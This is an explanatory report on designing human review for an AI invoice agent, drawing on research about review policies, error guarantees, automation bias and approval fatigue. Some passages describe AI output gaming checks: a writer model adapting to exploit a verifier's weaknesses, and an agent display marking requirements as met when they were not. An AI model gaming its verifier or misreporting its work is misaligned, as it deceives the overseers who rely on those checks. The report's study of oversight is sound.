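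Simpler checks take less time. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a system that reads invoices and shows reviewers the extracted fields next to the original. A review takes about 45 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds for fully manual processing. But these reviewers check whether the software copied the invoice correctly, which is easier than checking whether the company should pay it.

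Full review may also become less thorough as volume grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a firm that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, but the approval is not evidence that they did.

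Most companies will want a review policy, a rule that decides which outputs a person checks and which are released without review. The share released without review is the automation rate. The agent's average accuracy is little help in choosing a policy. Suppose the agent makes 30 errors in 1,000 invoices. If all 30 are on invoices in foreign currencies, staff can review those invoices and release the rest. If the errors have nothing visible in common, 200 reviews will reach only six of them on average.

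### How READY chooses a review policy

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for choosing and testing such a policy. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Applied to invoices, it has five steps:

1. Define success. An invoice might count as right only if the account, amount and payment date are all correct and the agent broke no safeguard.
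2. Run the agent on representative cases. Save each result, whether it was right, and any warning sign that was visible at the time, such as the agent's stated confidence.
3. Try different policies on the saved results, such as reviewing everything below 90% confidence or everything below 95%. Choose the cheapest one that meets the company's reliability target.
4. Freeze that policy.
5. Apply it to cases that played no part in the choice. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range reaches the target.

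The reliability in the third step covers the agent and the reviewer together:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the automation rate, *a* is the share of released outputs that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed outputs that are correct after review.

The company can compare many review policies on one set of saved runs because the review happens after the agent has finished. If a person can correct the agent during a run, the correction changes the later steps, so the company has to run or simulate each policy separately.

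### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 agents and 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and state its confidence in its answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent and the other half to test it.

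Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a month, that is a difference of 96 reviews a month.

The gap comes from discrimination, or how well each agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The published results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's answers released without review were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

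Two other agents show how a policy can fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels, none of which gave a usable threshold, so it qualified only with a person reviewing every case. GLM-5.2 needed review on just 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2% on the unseen half, but it didn't qualify because the lower end of its range was 72.5%. To guard against such near misses, the researchers had required each policy to reach 81% on the first half of the cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

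The results depend heavily on the reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases end up right, but didn't measure it. They also repeated the calculation with other values:

| Reviewed cases that end up right (assumed) | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two agents are almost equal if reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs far more review than Sonnet 5 if reviewers are weaker. The assumption about reviewers also limits how reliable a policy can be. Because the released answers were less reliable than the reviewed ones, no policy in the main analysis could exceed 90%, and every agent needed review on more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%. READY reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which a policy still qualifies, which was 80.5% for GPT-5.4's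 policy and 67.7% for Sonnet 5's. A company can compare that rate with its own reviewers' success rate.

A target of 76% is also very low for most businesses. It would allow 240 wrong invoices in 1,000, and the invoice agent, which is 97% accurate, would meet it without any review. The study is good evidence that agents with equal accuracy can need different amounts of review, but not that these agents could meet a finance department's standards.

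### Other warning signs

An agent's stated confidence is often a weak guide to its errors, as the reliability tests showed, so a review policy should also use what the business knows about its cases. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever the agent's confidence. This reduced the share of answers needing review by 2 to 5 percentage points on average for the same reliability, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. It helped because "indeterminate" answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for a definite yes or no.

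The accounts-payable lead can look for similar groups without any software skills by listing the agent's past errors in a spreadsheet and sorting them by supplier, currency, amount and account. If a third of the errors are on repair invoices, but only 4% of all invoices are for repairs, reviewing every repair invoice is an obvious start.

Fixed checks can help too, as long as they test for the error that matters. The system that Gosmar and Zenezini describe sends a document to a person if its confidence is below a threshold, typically 80% to 90%, or if the document fails a check, such as whether the subtotal and tax add up to the total. When the sums agree, the system raises its confidence in those fields to near certainty. That is reasonable for copied amounts, but matching sums are no evidence that the account code is right, and the $4,800 packing-machine repair would have passed this check.

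In a test on 100 documents, Gosmar and Zenezini's system got 92.5% right on its own and 98.5% with human correction. They also report a 97% automation rate, but they count every document that stayed in their system instead of going to an older process, even if a person corrected it. Buyers comparing products should ask what each vendor counts as automated.

### Proving that a threshold is safe

READY sets a single target for reviewed and unreviewed work combined, so good reviewers can make up for a poor threshold. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) instead limits the error rate among answers that nobody reviews.

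Their method uses two models. One writes an answer, and the other, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises its answer and the verifier scores it again, up to a set number of rounds. The company releases the first answer that passes, and an expert takes over if none does. A policy consists of a threshold and a limit on the number of rounds.

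An answer can pass and still be wrong, for example because both models used figures from the wrong year. Extra rounds can make this more likely. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026), Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut point out that a writer that adapts to the verifier's feedback can find answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, so a verifier that is reliable on single answers may let through more bad answers as the rounds continue. Cho and Sun saw something similar on their hardest questions. With a threshold of 0.90, 13% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first passed later.

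Experts therefore label a sample of the answers that pass. For each policy, Cho and Sun count *R*, the labelled answers that it would have released, and *B*, the number of those that are wrong. They then ask how likely so few errors would be if the policy's true error rate were exactly at the limit *α*:

*p* = P(Bin(*R*, *α*) ≤ *B*)

Bin(*R*, *α*) is the number of errors in *R* independent answers that each have probability *α* of being wrong. A small *p* is evidence that the true error rate is below the limit. Testing many policies makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the method makes each test stricter, using a version of the standard Holm correction. It then picks the approved policy with the highest automation rate. If it approves none, experts handle every task.

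This guarantee holds even if the verifier's scores are inaccurate. If they are poor, the method allows less automation, or none. Cho and Sun set the guarantee's failure rate at 10%, so the chosen policy may exceed the limit in up to one calibration in ten.

### What 5,000 labels bought

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with a 5% limit on errors. They kept 1,000 questions for the final test and repeated the calibration 30 times. For comparison, they tried simple rules that release an answer after several high verifier scores in a row.

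| Rule | Automation rate | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method, 1,000 labels | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method, 5,000 labels | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.30% | 0.00% |

All the simple rules either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.30% of the questions.

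The AI was the same throughout, and the average share of questions automated rose from 2.50% to 24.17% because the method approved a policy more often when it had more labels. With 1,000 labels, it approved a policy in 3 of the 30 repetitions, and with 5,000 labels it approved the same policy in 29. This policy allowed up to ten rounds and released an answer only on a perfect score, which automated 25% of the test questions. The other repetitions automated none, so each average combines results of 25% and 0%.

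The winning policy is a simple confidence rule. A company that had guessed it would have got the same automation immediately, but without the labels it would have had no evidence that the rule was safe. The 1.20% comes from three wrong answers among 250, so the true rate could be around 3%, which is still within the limit. The experiment took its labels from the benchmark's answer key, which the researchers had corrected, rather than from experts, so it didn't test how consistently accountants would label such answers.

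Five thousand labels at four minutes each would take 333 hours, which is a lot of work to automate a quarter of the questions. The number is large partly because Cho and Sun spread the labels over three thresholds. Answers passed the two lower thresholds much more often, so only about one label in eight went to an answer with a perfect score.

On 1,676 especially hard questions, the method approved no policy at the 5% limit, even with 800 labels, although the strictest policy had an error rate of only 1.48% in the calibration data. A policy that fails a test like this may be unsafe, or the company may just have too few labels.

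### How many answers experts have to label

A company needs far fewer labels if it tests one policy that it chose in advance. By the same calculation as for the 300 test invoices, 59 labels that show no errors are enough to support a 5% limit at 95% confidence, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 5%.

If the lead compares 20 policies, each test has to be stricter. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of a false pass equally among them, so each policy gets 0.25%. For a policy to pass with *n* error-free answers, 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> must be at most 0.0025, so each policy needs at least 117 answers. Cho and Sun's version of Holm's method is somewhat less strict because it relaxes the test after each approval.

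| Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free labels, one policy | Error-free labels for each of 20 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the formula behind these figures, which again assumes that the cases are independent.

Each policy needs labels for the answers it would release, but policies can share labels. If the agent reports 97% confidence on an invoice, every policy with a threshold of 97% or lower would release it, so one label for that invoice counts for all of them.

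The figures in the table are minimums. They allow no errors, so even a good policy will often fail. A policy with a true error rate of 1.2% has only a 49% chance of giving 59 answers without an error. With 124 labels, the test can allow two errors, and the same policy would pass 81% of the time. The lead has to fix the number of labels in advance, because stopping at 59 if there are no errors and otherwise continuing to 124 would give a bad policy two chances to pass.

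A 5% error limit makes little sense for the invoice agent, which gets only 3% of invoices wrong before any review. A 1% limit on errors in the unreviewed invoices would be more useful, but it requires at least 299 labels, or about 20 hours of checking.

### Thirty errors in 1,000 invoices

Suppose the lead's policy sends 200 of the 1,000 invoices to a reviewer, and these contain 18 of the 30 errors. The reviewer catches 12.

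| | Invoices | Errors by the agent | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 200 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Released without review | 800 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Review takes about 13 hours a month and reduces the errors from 30 to 18. The policy is useful, since 200 invoices picked at random would contain only six errors, but most of the remaining errors are on invoices that nobody reviewed. The error rate among those invoices is 1.5%, which is above a 1% limit.

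A reviewer's record can look better than it is. After review, 194 of the 200 invoices are right, a success rate of 97% in READY's terms. But most of them were right before the review, and the reviewer missed a third of the errors. A company should therefore judge its reviewers by the share of errors they catch.

In general, the number of errors that remain is

*E* × (1 − *f* × *d*)

where *E* is the number of errors the agent makes, *f* is the share of them that the policy sends to review, and *d* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Here that is 30 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.667) = 18. The formula lets the lead compare possible improvements:

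| Change | Errors remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Review another 200 invoices, picked at random from the other 800 | 16 |
| The policy sends 24 of the errors to review instead of 18 | 14 |
| The reviewer catches every error in the 200 | 12 |
| The policy sends all 30 errors to review | 10 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 9 |

Doubling the amount of review is the weakest option, because it takes another 13 hours and catches about two more errors. The strongest option is to make the agent err less often. If it made 20 errors instead of 30, 12 would remain after review, as many as with a perfect reviewer. One missing rule in the instructions may account for several errors a month, so this change can also take the least time.

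However, the gain depends on which errors the new instruction prevents. If it prevents ten that the reviewer would have caught anyway, the company still has 18. The lead should start with the kinds of error that turn up on unreviewed invoices.

Because the shares *f* and *d* are multiplied, raising the lower one helps more. In this example they are nearly equal, so both deserve attention. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-aid payments, varied the two separately. When only the cases flagged by AI went to review, 17 jurisdictions reached their error target if the AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, and 21 if it flagged all of them. A lower rate of successful human correction also gave 17, and a higher rate 21. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to between 24 and 27, because it could find errors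 that the AI had missed.

More review is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. Lonkar compares the expected loss from releasing an output with the cost of the review plus the loss from errors that remain after it. For a reviewer who catches a fixed share of errors, review pays when

chance of an error × share caught × loss per error > cost of a review

Suppose a four-minute review costs $4. Reviewing the 200 selected invoices, which have an error rate of 9%, saves money if an average error costs more than about $67. Reviewing the other 800, which have an error rate of 1.5%, saves money only if an average error costs more than $400. Correcting a wrong account code may cost less than that, while a duplicate payment could easily cost more. A single confidence threshold for every kind of invoice is therefore rarely the best policy.

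### When the evidence expires

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if both models, their settings and the mix of tasks stay the same. Chatrath and colleagues sort changes by how much work they require. If the company changes only its target or its estimate of review costs, it can recalculate from the saved runs. If it changes its definition of a right answer, it can often regrade the saved runs. If the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases change, it must rerun the agent and repeat the qualification.

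A change in company policy can also make correct work wrong. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that handles a $45,000 invoice under an outdated procedure, which lets invoices below $50,000 skip review by the purchasing department. The company has since lowered the limit to $25,000. The agent follows its instructions and approves the invoice, although the order still shows purchasing's approval as pending. This would have counted as correct under any labels made before the change.

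Other changes are harder to notice. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past labels alone cannot guarantee today's error rate. The same history is compatible with a current rate of 0% or 100% unless the company assumes something about how quickly the rate can change. That assumption has to come from judgement or experience, since the old labels cannot confirm it.

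Deng's method adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. Suppose a sample of unreviewed invoices supports an upper limit of 1.5% on their error rate, the labels are three months old on average, and the lead assumes that the rate rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points a month. Today's limit is then 1.5% + 3 × 0.2%, or 2.1%. If the company tolerates only 2%, those invoices go back to review until newer labels are available.

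The new labels have to come from random checks of the invoices that the policy releases, because corrections to reviewed invoices don't measure errors in the other 800. Forty random checks a month would take under three hours, but with an error rate of 1.5% they have only a 45% chance of finding an error, so the evidence builds up slowly. Deng found that too few checks delay automation and too many use up the time it was supposed to save. In tests on three sets of financial-crime data, with simulated checks and no allowance for change, the method automated 67% to 84% of cases. People still had to look at 24% to 46% of all cases, including the random checks.

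### Rare large losses

All these calculations count errors without regard to their cost. Suppose 18 errors remain in both April and May, an error rate of 1.8% each month. In April, all 18 are wrong account codes that cost $50 each to correct, or $900 in total. In May, 17 are wrong account codes and one is a $5,000 payment to a supplier that the company had already paid, or $5,850 in total.

Averages over different fields can mislead in the same way. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can always rank one system above another that does better on a critical item. Suppose an agent fills in ten equally weighted fields, and always gets the payment amount wrong and the other nine right. It scores 90%, more than an agent that is right 85% of the time on every field. Lonkar therefore recommends a separate error limit for each critical field, such as the amount or the supplier, so that good results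 on other fields can't offset its errors. This requires more evidence, since showing with 95% confidence that five fields all meet a 1% limit takes 459 error-free invoices, compared with 299 for a single limit.

READY has an optional limit on the worst losses, based on a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. This is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. Among 1,000 invoices, the worst 1% is ten, and their average loss is $50 in April and $545 in May. But this average depends on very few cases. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases in their final test, so the worst 1% would be fewer than four. They advise reporting insufficient evidence when the sample is too small.

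For the invoice agent, a fixed rule based on value is more practical. The $5,000 cap already limits the loss from one wrong payment, and the lead could also send every invoice above $2,000 to a reviewer, regardless of the agent's confidence score. If 60 of the unreviewed invoices exceed that amount each month, reviewing them would take four hours. At the 1.5% error rate, those 60 would contain about one error, far too few to show within a year that the agent handles large invoices safely without review.

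## Reviewing the agent's work without being misled

In the example above, the reviewer missed six of the 18 errors in the invoices that the policy sent for review. People in experiments often do worse. An agent's work usually comes with a list of steps, sources and explanations, which can make a wrong result look right.

### Twelve people and three everyday tasks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve participants. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a log of its actions and screenshots. The participants all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They knew more about agents than most office staff do, but they had no special knowledge of the tasks, unlike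 an accounts-payable lead who checks an agent's work on invoices.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

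The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The cart held only two items, but the log listed three, and the participant believed it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

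### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a written answer with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The last was a list of the requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. In the second study, participants used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one.

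| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list of requirements did best but took longest. Each display was tested on its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

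For the third study, the researchers built the list into the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The published percentages and averages imply the counts in this table:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
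| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. Finding an error took 41 seconds less with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the two gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The published figure is −0.65 because the time decreased. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gain in accuracy was 0.18, below the threshold for a small effect. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error was 0.85, a large effect.

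All three figures are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may not save any time. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy could have improved a lot or fallen moderately. The interval for participants' confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The study therefore doesn't rule out that better displays can help people find errors, but this display didn't reduce the number of wrong answers that participants accepted. The two extra correct verdicts came from participants rejecting fewer right answers.

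Ordinary reviewers may do worse than these participants, many of whom redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

The new display also put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Any company could make the same mistake by accident. If the lead uses a checklist for invoices, the reviewer, not the agent, should fill it in from the records.

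### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A colleague who knows which documents to open for an invoice has usually done the job before and will probably read them correctly, so their choice of documents is a sensible way to judge them. An agent can find the right documents and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as the best models in APEX-Accounting typically did. A summary of the steps hides this kind of mistake, because it would contain the words "compared the invoice with the delivery note" whether the agent read the quantity as 80 boxes or 100.

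The agent's process is still worth checking, because a strange process is a good reason to suspect an error. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked one of the criteria. Suppose that 9% of the reviewed invoices are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the correct invoices and 80% of the wrong ones. If the process looks reasonable, the chance of an error falls only to 7.7%, but if it looks strange, the chance rises to 28%.

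The mere presence of evidence reassured people too. Some participants accepted wrong answers because supporting screenshots were available, though they hadn't opened all of them. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong AI output, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For an invoice, a link to the quantity on the delivery note is probably more useful than a paragraph explaining why the payment is correct.

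### How the idea of "correct" changes during review

Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One had asked for all the tuna recipes, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". Of the three people who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average, one the highest and one the weekend price. Others added dishes to their order after seeing the menu.

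This is often reasonable, since people may not know what they want until they see a result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain important partly for this reason. In accounting, however, it can lead the reviewer to judge the agent's output by a standard taken from that same output. For example, the agent might attach an email in which the cleaning contractor states its hours, instead of the site manager's confirmation of them, and the reviewer might decide that the email is enough.

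To prevent this, the lead can write down the conditions for approval before the reviewer sees any results. If a case suggests that a condition is too strict, the reviewer notes the case, and the lead decides whether to change the condition for the next month's invoices.

### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and to overlook problems because the system didn't flag them.

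Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. In 12 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. On those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

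Other studies found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared four studies that found none with studies that did. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, and three more studies of that kind found only weak evidence of bias. This is encouraging for staff who review invoices they understand, though the radiologists' results show that expertise doesn't always protect against the bias.

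Research on accountants also suggests that a reviewer's experience matters. Stanford's business school describes a study by Choi and Xie in which senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept the AI's output, even when the AI had flagged it as uncertain. A company that gives invoice review to its newest clerk because the work looks simple may be choosing the wrong person.

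For lawyers, most of the evidence comes from failures that became public. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving material invented by AI, such as fictitious court cases. Nobody knows how many documents lawyers checked properly, so this number doesn't give an error rate. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. Seeing an error may make people more careful, or careful students may find more fabrications.

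Attitude and effort also affect how well people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a less favourable view of AI changed more of its correct suggestions but were more accurate overall, because they let fewer errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work. The lead should therefore make rejecting an entry as quick as approving it, because a form that requires one click to approve but a written explanation to reject encourages approval.

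### Giving the agent a name and a job title

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers review work differently when a company presents its AI as an employee. They gave finance managers five budgets and human resources managers five job descriptions to review in 20 minutes. All the documents had built-in errors. Some managers were told that an AI tool had written the drafts, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

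The researchers scored 813 managers on F1, which combines the share of errors a person catches with the share of flagged items that are errors. A perfect score is 1, and managers in the AI-tool group averaged 0.48. Across the whole sample, the label made no detectable difference.

Calling the agent ALEX-3 instead of an "AI tool" did make a difference among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, the score was 0.44 for the "AI tool" and about 0.07 lower for ALEX-3, a drop of 16%. Managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, and they assigned themselves less of the responsibility. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles said in an interview with Dunham (2026), published in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

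The result needs confirmation, because about 23% of managers in the initial survey worked at such companies, which suggests only about 60 people per label in this group. But Wiles recommends a precaution that is easy to take, which is to give each agent one named person who answers for its mistakes. The company should also be careful with second reviews. When another review was free, 98% of managers in the AI-tool group asked for one, and a reviewer who expects a colleague to check everything again has less reason to look closely.

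### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies the term to users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file.

Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

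Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own company's money. The decline over a session is still consistent with fatigue, but it may also appear because the testers who reach 50 requests are the ones who approve quickly.

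Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but it also lets them see what the agent is trying to achieve. The invoice process could likewise show all of a supplier's payments for the week together instead of asking for approval of each one.

The lead can watch for fatigue by recording how long each review takes. If the average falls from four minutes to one while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer has probably stopped opening the delivery notes.

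### Loss of skill

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to do the rest and watch the machine. When something unusual happens, the operator has to take over, which requires more skill than normal operation. But people keep a skill by using it, and the machine now does the work that used to give them practice.

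Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. A clerk who has processed thousands of invoices by hand knows that a certain supplier always delivers in two parts. A clerk hired after the agent was introduced may never learn this, and so won't notice when the agent pays for both parts after the first delivery.

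Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An invoice reviewer has more to do than someone watching a dial, so the limit may not apply exactly. It is probably most relevant to scanning a long list of payments that are nearly all correct.

Reviewing an agent's work gets harder as the agent improves. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each invoice comes across an error about every 45 minutes if the error rate is 9%, but only about every seven hours if it is 1%. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes economic research with a similar conclusion, that the more reliable the AI is, the more a company has to pay people to keep checking it. Some companies may therefore rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable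 system that keeps staff alert.

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The lead can do something similar with the random checks of unreviewed invoices by having staff process 20 of the 40 without seeing the agent's work. Each of those invoices takes six minutes instead of four, which adds 40 minutes a month. The work keeps the clerks in practice and produces new labelled cases for testing the agent.

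### The case that supervision wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It claims that supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge that good supervision requires. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents is indirect. For example, it cites developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well a clerk can still spot a wrong invoice after a year of reviewing. The effect is plausible, but its size in office work is unknown.

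Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply is stronger for someone watching an agent live than for an invoice reviewer, who sees finished work and can spend four minutes on it. The reviewer may well adapt, but only if someone tells them which of their approvals turned out to be wrong.

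Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that they will not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or leave the reader stuck on one idea, and no display prevents the fatigue of a long session. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this view, since its improved display raised people's confidence but did not change the number of errors they missed.

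The remaining objection is that human review will become obsolete as models get better at doing what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that developers train models partly on people's approval, so tired reviewers could teach a model to produce work that is easy to approve. That effect is speculative, and models have improved so quickly that companies will probably be able to drop some kinds of review. But even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will pay the cleaning contractor too early if nobody has told it about the phone call.

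### How developers supervise agents

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents at work comes from programmers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings mainly describe one well-resourced company.

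The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. To keep up with the volume, they relied on four shortcuts when reviewing. An invoice reviewer could easily fall into the same habits:

| Developers' shortcut | Equivalent for invoices | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | Read the agent's summary of its steps | The agent matched the invoice to the wrong order |
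| Treat passed tests as proof | Approve when the invoice and order totals match | The account code is wrong |
| Skim for anything odd | Scroll through the day's payments | A repair recorded as equipment looks normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Accept its treatment of a foreign tax | The reviewer can't recognise a wrong answer |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They read every line, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Reading everything is a weak safeguard when the reader doesn't know enough to judge it. The lead's company should send invoices with unfamiliar tax or contract questions to someone who knows the subject, even if the lead normally reviews everything else.

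Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. They expect less experienced users to have more trouble than these developers, though they didn't test this. Developers have tools that the lead lacks, such as software that highlights every changed line and tests that run in seconds. But several developers in the study found that code they hadn't written took a long time to understand, whereas an invoice is short and the lead can compare it with orders, delivery notes and bank statements.

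### A review procedure for the invoice agent

The following six-step procedure has not been tested as a whole. Experiments support forming an expectation first and, less directly, checking the result against records. Checking totals, looking for missing items and sampling approved work are established practice in accounting and auditing. Planting errors has a precedent in aviation security, where software adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags to test the screeners.

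Before looking at the agent's result, the reviewer reads the invoice and writes down the account, amount and payment date they expect. In a spreadsheet, the lead can hide the agent's columns until the reviewer has filled in their own. A reviewer who has written "maintenance" for the packing-machine repair will notice that the agent chose "equipment", while one who sees "equipment" first may think of a reason it makes sense. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they decide before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same method but warn that users may dislike systems that work this way. At 20 seconds per invoice, the step adds a little over an hour a month for a team that reviews 200 invoices a month.

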